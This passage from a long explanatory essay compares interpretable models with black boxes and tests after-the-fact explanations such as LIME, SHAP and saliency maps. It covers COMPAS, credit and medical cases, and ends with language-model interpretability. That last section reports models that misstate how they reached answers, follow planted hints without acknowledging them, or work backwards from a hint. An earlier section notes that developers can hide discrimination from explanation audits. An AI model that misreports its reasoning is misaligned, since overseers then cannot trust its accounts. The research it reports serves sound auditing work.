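1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
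4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) tested lists like this on 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores before trial. In each of ten rounds, the lists were trained on nine-tenths of the records and tested on the rest. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Results varied by about 1.8 points between rounds, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

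CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce error by at least half a percentage point. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can form about 211 million lists of four rules. It didn't have to check them all because the first rule that matches a person decides their case, so rules added at the end can't undo earlier mistakes.

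Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If the first rule of another list already misclassifies 36% of all people, that list's total can't fall below 0.365, so the program can discard every list that begins with that rule. It also keeps only the best ordering of any set of rules. Once it has examined or discarded every possible opening, the best list it has found must be optimal. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on the Florida data.

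The proof covers only the training data and lists built from those conditions, so another kind of model might still predict new cases better. Angelino and colleagues therefore ran several other methods, including random forests, and found no significant differences in accuracy. But they ran those methods with default settings and gave them only 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, so a complex model had little detail to use.

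COMPAS is also a poor example of complex machine learning. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison does show that its 130-odd inputs added little accuracy. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy with a logistic regression that used only age and prior convictions. CORELS did about as well when restricted to the same two facts.

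A credit-scoring competition produced a similar result that year. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default on home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable additive model and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well, though she was a competitor herself.

Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them before the next attempt.

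### Newer rivals

The methods have improved since then. *TabArena*, a public benchmark, compares them on 51 data sets and ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabArena* (2025) gave these results for single, tuned models:

| Method | Elo | Average error reduction from switching to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 1236 | 15.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
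| TabM (neural network) | 1455 | 7.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |

Boosted-tree models such as CatBoost add up many decision trees that can each combine several inputs, whereas the explainable boosting machine limits each term to one or two. An Elo gap of 239 implies that CatBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of data sets, though by smaller margins than that win rate might suggest. If the average error figures held for a data set on which the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.850, CatBoost would reach about 0.862.

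Pretrained models have since overtaken boosted trees on this benchmark. Developers train them on many other tables, and a hospital or bank can then supply its own records as examples and get predictions straight away. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported in September that a version of its own model ranked first. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked a different one, Kumo-Tabular, first among the models it listed, ahead of 95% of its rivals on an average data set. *TabTune* (2025) estimates that pretrained models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. So the gap between the best readable model and the best model of any kind has probably widened since Rudin wrote.

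But the ranking doesn't hold everywhere. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared a pretrained model with XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on medical data. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759) and lower on diabetes and heart disease. On heart disease, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.898 and logistic regression 0.895, against 0.851 for XGBoost, according to figures that Liyanage and Thayasivam took from the explainable boosting machine's developers.

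Interactions between inputs are one reason for the variation. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) measured the errors of several additive models in predicting bicycle hire. The typical error was 100 bicycles with one curve per input and 49 once the model could combine pairs of inputs, presumably because the busiest hours depend on whether people are going to work. On a diabetes data set, by contrast, adding pairs raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831.

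Koike also argues that the usual curves and pair plots are too jagged for anyone to check. He replaced them with 15 simple functions shaped like hills or valleys, each using at most two inputs. His model had an error of 66 on the bicycle data and an AUC of 0.824 on the diabetes data. A developer who wants a model that people can actually read may therefore have to give up a little more accuracy than the benchmarks for additive models suggest.

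It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 data sets. On the 79 that required a yes-or-no prediction, it found no stable ranking, and the size and structure of the data did little to help predict which method would do best. A lender that buys a black box after one readable model performs poorly may have missed another readable model that would have worked better.

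### A test on one task

A hospital or lender learns most from comparing models on its own task. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. They decided beforehand that AUC differences below 0.005 would be too small to matter.

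| Model | AUC with all 39 inputs | AUC without two suspect inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| CatBoost | 0.893 | 0.844 |
| TabICL (pretrained) | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The suspect inputs were a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which people often get because of a heart attack. A screening tool can't rely on them to find people whose heart disease nobody has noticed. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst models. Anyone who compared a black box that used those inputs with a readable model that didn't would have mistakenly blamed the readable model's lower score on its readability.

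The explainable boosting machine scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. The models also worked almost as well on the following year's survey without retraining. However, TabICL is older than the pretrained models that now lead the benchmarks. The models also identified past heart attacks, which is easier than predicting future ones.

With the same cut-off for both sexes, the boosting machine detected 89% of the men's heart attacks and 75% of the women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed this gap by editing the model's curves, but setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, including for XGBoost. Being able to read the model helped them see where the gap came from, though they didn't need this to fix it.

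### Why simple models often keep up

Rudin's explanation is the Rashomon set, the group of models with similar accuracy. In symbols:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

Here f* is the best model and ε is a small margin, such as one percentage point.

Noise makes this set larger. Suppose two models agree about 900 of 1,000 defendants and disagree about the other 100. If the recorded facts determined who would reoffend, and the first model was right about all 100, the second would make 100 more mistakes and be 10 percentage points less accurate, which would put it well outside the set. Now suppose instead that each of the 100 has a 55% chance of reoffending and nothing in the records allows a better estimate. If one model predicts that all of them will reoffend and the other predicts that none will, the first will be right about roughly 55 and the second about 45. The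 gap falls to about one point, so both models are in the set.

A complex model draws many fine distinctions between cases, but when outcomes are highly uncertain, most of these distinctions barely affect its error. A developer can remove those and get a simpler model that is almost as accurate. Rudin therefore expects a large set of models with similar accuracy to include an interpretable one.

But a set could also be large because it contains many variations on one complicated pattern. The argument is most convincing for reoffending and loan default, where much depends on unrecorded events. It is weaker where outcomes follow closely from a combination of inputs, as with the bicycles.

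### Equally good models, different decisions

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for disagreements between equally good models, such as the two breast-lesion scores. Short rule lists can disagree in the same way. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it predicted arrest for anyone with more than three priors and anyone under 25 with two or three. That list was about as accurate as the ones that also used sex, but it gives different answers for some people:

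| Person | List printed above | List without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 19, no priors | Arrest | No arrest |
| Woman of 24, two priors | No arrest | Arrest |
| Man of 30, five priors | Arrest | Arrest |

Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about up to 20% of them, if they are never wrong about the same person. At the error rates in the Florida data, two models could disagree about up to roughly 67% of people.

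Accuracy alone therefore can't justify the prediction about the 19-year-old man. The court also needs a reason for choosing a list that uses his sex. Black boxes have the same problem, but it is much easier to spot when both models are only a few lines long.

### Images and text

Interpretable models do well on tabular data partly because someone has already turned the raw information into meaningful variables. Lumadjeng and colleagues tried to build a points score for card fraud from data that contained only anonymised combinations of the original variables. Performance fell from 0.675 to 0.018 on a measure suited to rare outcomes, where guessing would give 0.002. Part of the loss came from their crude cut-offs, but it is also hard to choose sensible cut-offs for variables with no clear meaning.

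Pixels present the same difficulty. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that interpretability has to mean something different for raw data, and suggests visual explanations for images. The bird-recognition networks that Rudin describes take this approach, using patches of the training photographs as prototypes. For a new photograph, the network calculates

score for a species = Σ weight of prototype k × its best match anywhere in the photograph

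and chooses the species with the highest score.

Rudin describes these networks as approximately as accurate as the ones they were built from. In the original tests, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues published in 2019, they were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying 200 species of bird. A loss of that size may be acceptable in a birdwatching app, but it would be serious in cancer screening.

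The prototypes are also harder for people to interpret than they look. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make the network match a prototype to an unrelated part of the bird. In experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2022, people who saw explanations of image classifiers, including prototype models, tended to trust the predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

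Prototypes could still expose some serious faults. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. A doctor who saw that word offered as a prototype would know at once that something was wrong.

Text is in between, since single words have meanings but much depends on how they combine. A readable model could give each word in a medical report a weight and add up the weights, but it would handle "no sign of cancer" poorly. A model that handles such phrases well has to represent context, which quickly makes its calculation too long to follow. Some researchers are trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start.

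### What one point costs

A lender that decides 100,000 applications with a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes. Some would be loans to people who default and others refusals of people who would have repaid, and the two kinds of mistake harm different people. By contrast, a one-point fall in AUC means that the model ranks 1,000 more of every 100,000 pairs in the wrong order, where each pair has one person who defaults and one who repays. The number of decisions that change depends on where the lender sets its cut-off.

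A readable model's mistakes may also be easier to correct. Suppose a black box gets 15,000 of the 100,000 applications wrong and a readable model gets 16,000 wrong. If nobody can spot the black box's mistakes, the readable model matches it once staff and applicants correct one in 16 of the readable model's mistakes. That seems achievable where many errors come from wrong data, but much less so where people have little information beyond the score.

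Rudin is right that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data with meaningful variables, and a seller who claims one should have to demonstrate it. Her critics have the stronger case on images, and even on tabular data they can fairly reply that the most accurate models are now usually complex, and that a gap of a point or two in accuracy affects many people when a system decides millions of cases.

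To find out whether interpretable models are less accurate for a particular use, a buyer should give every model the same inputs, leaving out anything that staff wouldn't know at the time of the decision. It should tune several kinds of interpretable model as carefully as the black box and decide in advance how large a difference in accuracy would matter. If two models give different predictions for 10% of cases, a test needs about 7,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and each of the Florida tests had only about 690.

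The buyer should then repeat the comparison on later cases, with its own staff using each model. A doctor or loan officer may be better at judging when to overrule a readable model than a black box, or may overrule the readable model when it is right. Testing the models alone doesn't show either effect.

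## Are after-the-fact explanations true to the model?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica didn't have the COMPAS formula, so it fitted a linear model to defendants' scores. That model used race as well as age and criminal history, which ProPublica took as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except indirectly through ages and criminal histories that differ between groups.

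A stand-in can match every score a model gives and still use an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model gives 0 points for no prior offences, 3 for one and 4 for two, and doesn't use race. In the data, the white defendants have either none or two, and the Black defendants all have one. The rule "2 points for each prior offence, plus 1 for being Black" then gives every defendant the right score. The point for race only corrects the error from fitting a straight line to the model's curve. Real groups overlap, so the effect would be smaller. Rerunning COMPAS with only the race changed would show whether it uses race, but outsiders couldn't do that.

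A stand-in also usually disagrees with the model in some cases, and one that agrees 90% of the time misdescribes the model in at least one case in ten.

### How to test an explanation

A stricter test than agreement is to remove or change inputs and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure based on this kind of test, with scores from −1 to 1. A high score means that the inputs given the largest shares in the explanation also change the prediction most.

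An explanation can get a perfect score and still mislead. One example is the loan applicant with a missed payment and high credit use, whose estimated risk was 40%. The Shapley shares put the two inputs in the right order, so they would score 1, but they wrongly suggest that paying down debt wouldn't be enough to get the loan.

Scores also vary between data sets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well SHAP and LIME ranked inputs, on a scale where a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71, but on wine quality they scored 0.29 and 0.31. A bank therefore can't assume that a method will work on its data because it worked on someone else's.

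Another version of the test is to retrain the model without the inputs the explanation ranked highest and check whether accuracy falls. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use explanations without access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model, which may get the same information from other inputs.

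The most direct test is to build a model that relies on a known cue, as in the example of the wolves and the snow, and check whether the explanation identifies that cue. This gives a clear answer for the test model, but the real model may be more complicated.

### One patient, twenty explanations

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when the model and the case stay the same. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a neural network to predict sepsis from the records of 15,309 intensive-care patients. Each case had 600 inputs, with 25 measurements for each of 24 hours. They ran LIME 20 times on the same patient, using 1,000 altered copies of the patient's data each time, and compared the five highest-ranked inputs across runs.

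The overlap between two lists is the number of inputs on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five with two inputs in common therefore score 2/8, or 0.25. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two runs ranked the same input first only 37% of the time for the first patient and 31% for the second. LIME was more consistent on a model that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. Three inputs were in the top five in all 100 runs, and only the other two places varied.

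The instability arises because LIME makes its altered copies at random. When two inputs matter about equally, chance decides which one makes the list. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the gap between the two leading candidates is statistically significant, and to make more copies if it isn't. The number needed is about

n′ = n · (Z* / Z)²

where n is the current number of copies, Z is the size of the gap in standard errors, and Z* is the size required for significance. If 1,000 copies give a gap of 0.5 standard errors and the requirement is 1.645, LIME needs about 10,800 copies. With a limit of 100,000 copies, the lists of five matched completely for the first sepsis patient and had an average overlap of 0.78 for the second.

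This solves the problem of chance, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few inputs might not suit a network like theirs. LIME also tends to be least stable for the models that most need explaining. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) notes that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but aren't always stable for nonlinear ones.

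*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) examines whether similar cases get similar explanations. For a case x with explanation E(x), it uses the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

among nearby cases x′. Both LIME and SHAP can give neighbours very different explanations. This isn't always a fault in the method, because the model itself may treat neighbours differently. A faithful explanation of an erratic model has to be erratic too.

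### Maps of an untrained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They made maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map of why it labelled a picture "bird" should change completely.

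The maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The simple gradient map changed, as did the map from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Integrated Gradients adds up each pixel's effect along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of the bird after several layers were randomised, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map.

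In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The network memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. This may be why, in an example Rudin gives, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

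Later studies partly support the use of saliency maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted the correct object and looked different from the maps of a random network, and even Guided Backprop passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. So failing the original test doesn't show that a method is useless for every task. But a radiologist still can't tell from a convincing map's appearance whether it reflects anything the network learned.

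### The choice of reference

Shapley values have a weakness that remains even when a computer calculates them exactly. The shares divide up the difference between the applicant and a reference, and someone has to choose the reference. In the loan example, the choice completely changes the result:

| Reference applicant | Reference risk | Share of missed payment | Share of high credit use |
|---|---|---|---|
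| Neither problem | 10% | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |
| High credit use only | 15% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 0 points | 20 points |

If the reference applicant already has high credit use, switching that input to the real applicant's value does not change the score. The explanation then attributes all 25 points to the missed payment and no longer lists credit use as a reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

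Each row is correct, but the first compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, and the second with someone who also uses a lot of credit. If the lender doesn't state the reference, the applicant can't tell which comparison it made. The lender could also hide an embarrassing reason through its choice of reference. If it compared applicants only with others from the same district, the district's share would always be zero.

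SHAP normally averages over many people, but someone still has to choose who is in that reference group. If half the group has neither problem and half has only high credit use, the missed payment gets 21.25 points and high credit use gets 6.25. High credit use now looks like a minor reason, partly because it is common in the group.

When inputs are correlated, the choice of how SHAP fills in missing ones also affects the explanation. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are young with short credit histories, and the rest are older with long ones. The model uses only the length of the history, estimating a 30% risk for short histories and 10% for long ones. A young applicant's estimate is therefore 10 points above the 20% average. Interventional SHAP fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, and attributes all 10 points to credit history. Conditional SHAP fills them in from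 people who share the known inputs. Because knowing that someone is young is enough to predict a short history, it attributes 5 points to history and 5 to age, even though the model never uses age.

The conditional version can therefore mislead people in much the same way as ProPublica's stand-in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting the interventional version by default, and discussing the conditional one where the correlation is meaningful. That seems right for a refusal letter, which should describe the model. But the interventional version runs the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

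### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

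They then applied six methods to a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. Some of the measures also overstate agreement. One counts how many of the top five inputs two methods have in common, but two random lists of five from seven inputs would share about 3.6 on average.

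Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the loan applicant, LIME gave the missed payment 20 points, the Shapley formula gave it 17.5, and removing it lowered the risk by 25 points. Each figure is correct by its own definition. But a loan officer who hears that a bankruptcy counted both for and against a refusal won't know what to tell the applicant.

People often choose between conflicting explanations for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, 66.7% of the time and another method 7% of the time. About a third of the time, they cited a method's theory or how recent it was. About another third of the time, they said one explanation matched their intuition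 better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and could lead a hospital to reject an explanation that revealed something like the asthma problem.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to settle disagreements in their own work or didn't know how to settle them, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two used measures such as faithfulness.

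*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might help if the resulting models are easier to describe, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

### Hiding discrimination

The failures described so far could happen to an honest lender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also reviews research on deliberate deception. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could hide a model's discrimination from people who check it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods rely partly on the model's outputs for made-up people, and the model can treat real people differently.

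Popoola and Sheppard conclude that after-the-fact explanations can't certify that a model is fair. Regulators therefore have good reason to test a lender's model directly rather than accept the lender's explanations as proof of fairness.

### What shares can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from shares alone. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

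- The shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the reference.
- If the model only adds up separate effects of each input, each input's share is the one it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the person's value and that the reference includes values further away. The model must come from a family flexible enough to take the shapes in question near the person's value and change shape as needed elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

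Suppose someone wants to use the shares to tell whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output. For any rule they might follow,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

where each rate is the worst for any model in the family. They could do as well by tossing a coin.

The proof constructs models that have the same shares but behave in opposite ways near the person. Suppose credit use is the only input, the reference applicant uses 30% of their credit, and the real applicant uses 45%:

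| Credit use | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference) | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 45% (applicant) | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |

Credit use gets a share of 30 points in both models. But if the applicant cuts their credit use to 40%, the predicted risk falls in model A and rises in model B.

Few lenders would knowingly use model B, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such models are, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then checked whether one could tell from the shares if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

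Defenders can fairly reply that SHAP compares a person with a reference and was never meant to predict the effect of small changes, but people do use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula gives the chance of detecting such an effect with n random trials as

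1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

which is 92% for five trials. For ten inputs that can all change together, they put the number of trials at roughly 20,000. This is cheap for a credit model, but could be expensive for a very large one.

### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) extends this criticism to other methods. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the original decision left possible.

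By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact input value with them. A deep enough tree can isolate those cases and assign any outputs to any finite group of other people. Even an additive model has this problem if its curves can be jagged enough. SHAP would report the contribution of an applicant's age correctly, but the contribution could be very different for someone a month older.

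Ordinary counterfactuals are also uninformative for such trees, because they identify only one point where the decision changes. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest is informative, because anyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision, but practical search programs rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

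SHAP and counterfactuals become informative once the recipient knows that the tree has limited depth. This supports Rudin's view that explanations work best for models that are already simple. But the negative results are less decisive for credit, because they assume inputs that vary continuously, while lenders often use whole numbers or broad bands. Günther and Szabados's team proved that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, provided the data aren't confined to a narrow part of it.

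The positive results are also limited, because they don't measure how much information an explanation carries. A decision tree limited to 30 levels, for example, can still sort people into more than a billion groups. The team still thinks explanations can help with exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm.

### What would justify relying on an explanation

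Defenders of after-the-fact explanations have good answers to some of these problems. A lender can state which question the explanation answers and which reference it compares the applicant with. If the lender's model consists of decision trees, it can use TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values efficiently and so avoids sampling errors, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains. But exact values still depend on the reference, and they don't predict what will happen if the applicant changes something. If applicants will use the explanation to decide what to change, the lender has to test whether it works for that purpose.

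The test should check the conclusion that the recipient is likely to draw from the explanation. An applicant who reads that high credit use was a reason for refusal may conclude that reducing it will bring approval. The lender can check this by running the model once with the lower figure, and has little excuse not to do so before sending each letter. If the applicant might take a year to reduce their debt, the lender should also test the lower figure with the other time-dependent inputs moved forward a year.

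A regulator could check a random sample of letters in the same way. If it found no false statements in 300 letters, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all letters contained one. It should sample minority groups separately, because Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations tend to be worse for them.

Explanations of image models are harder to test, because nobody can remove only the pneumonia from an X-ray and run the model again. A hospital could instead add a small mark to some X-rays, train a copy of the network to rely on it, and see whether radiologists can detect that reliance from the saliency maps. If they can't, the hospital shouldn't rely on the maps to reveal real faults. If they can, it has some reason to use the maps to look for similar marks, but much less reason to trust them about the subtle tissue differences on which a diagnosis may depend.

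## Language models: the reasons they state and the computation inside them

A bank needs a separate method, such as SHAP, to explain a black-box credit score, but anyone can ask a language model for its reasons. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many explanations, so they usually give a fluent answer. That answer may not describe how the model reached its output. For a few outputs, researchers have looked inside the model and compared its stated reasons with its computation.

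### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found that it had calculated the answer differently. One pathway estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

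The last-digit pathway was also active in text that contains no sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" inside the model with "9 plus 9", its prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the pathway does arithmetic and isn't just active whenever numbers are nearby.

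Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe carrying. People misreport their reasons too, but a model's explanation can come from a different source than its skill. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of account as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, because although the explanation's first step resembles the last-digit pathway, Lindsey and colleagues reported nothing inside the model that resembled carrying.

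### Building an attribution graph

The researchers found these pathways with an attribution graph, which maps the steps from a prompt to one piece of output. A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore build a more readable substitute:

1. They train a large set of components, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. The training penalises having many features active at once, which tends to produce features with a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
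2. They label each feature they need by reading the texts that activate it.
3. They put the features in place of the neurons. The copy is imperfect. On a small test model, the best version chose the same next word as the original for 50% of test prompts.
4. For the one prompt they are studying, they add a correction for whatever the features missed. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The substitute's output now matches the original's exactly.
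5. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
6. They discard the features that matter least, which typically removes nine-tenths of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They group similar features by hand.
7. They return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contributions in step 5 follow a simple formula:

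contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the earlier feature's activity and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to the later feature. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 adds 1 to the later feature's input. The contributions add up to the whole input, so the graph describes the substitute exactly for that prompt. Step 7 matters because the original model could still produce the same output in another way, just as a substitute for COMPAS can match every score while using inputs that COMPAS ignores.

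Even when the graph passes the test, nobody can interpret the corrections from step 4, and the copied attention remains unexplained. A graph might show that an applicant's nationality affected the answer, but not why the model attended to it.

### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom worth asking about, and it chose visual disturbances.

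In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt did not mention. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which is common in those disorders.

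This is close to what a doctor would want from an explanation, and it agrees with the model's written rationale, which also named pre-eclampsia. But it was a textbook case. In a less clear one, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's suggested next question was about chest pain. Its written rationale was that chest pain could point to a heart attack and would make the case more urgent. Inside the model, the features for heart failure drew on the breathlessness and the swelling, but those for a heart attack or similar emergency received only weak input from any listed symptom. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions.

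"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. The paper warns against concluding from the pre-eclampsia case that such tools can replace medical experts in judging a model's answers.

### Hints that models leave out

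Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning could be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the text becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have played a part, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. In another version of the test, James Chua and Owain Evans got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same reasoning training. The rate evidently depends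 on the hint as well as the model, so none of these figures is a general measure of honesty.

Anthropic's researchers traced the model's internal computation in one such case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. The graph of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would produce that answer.

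Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a hint test on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, using three widely used models from 2025. They added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
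| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

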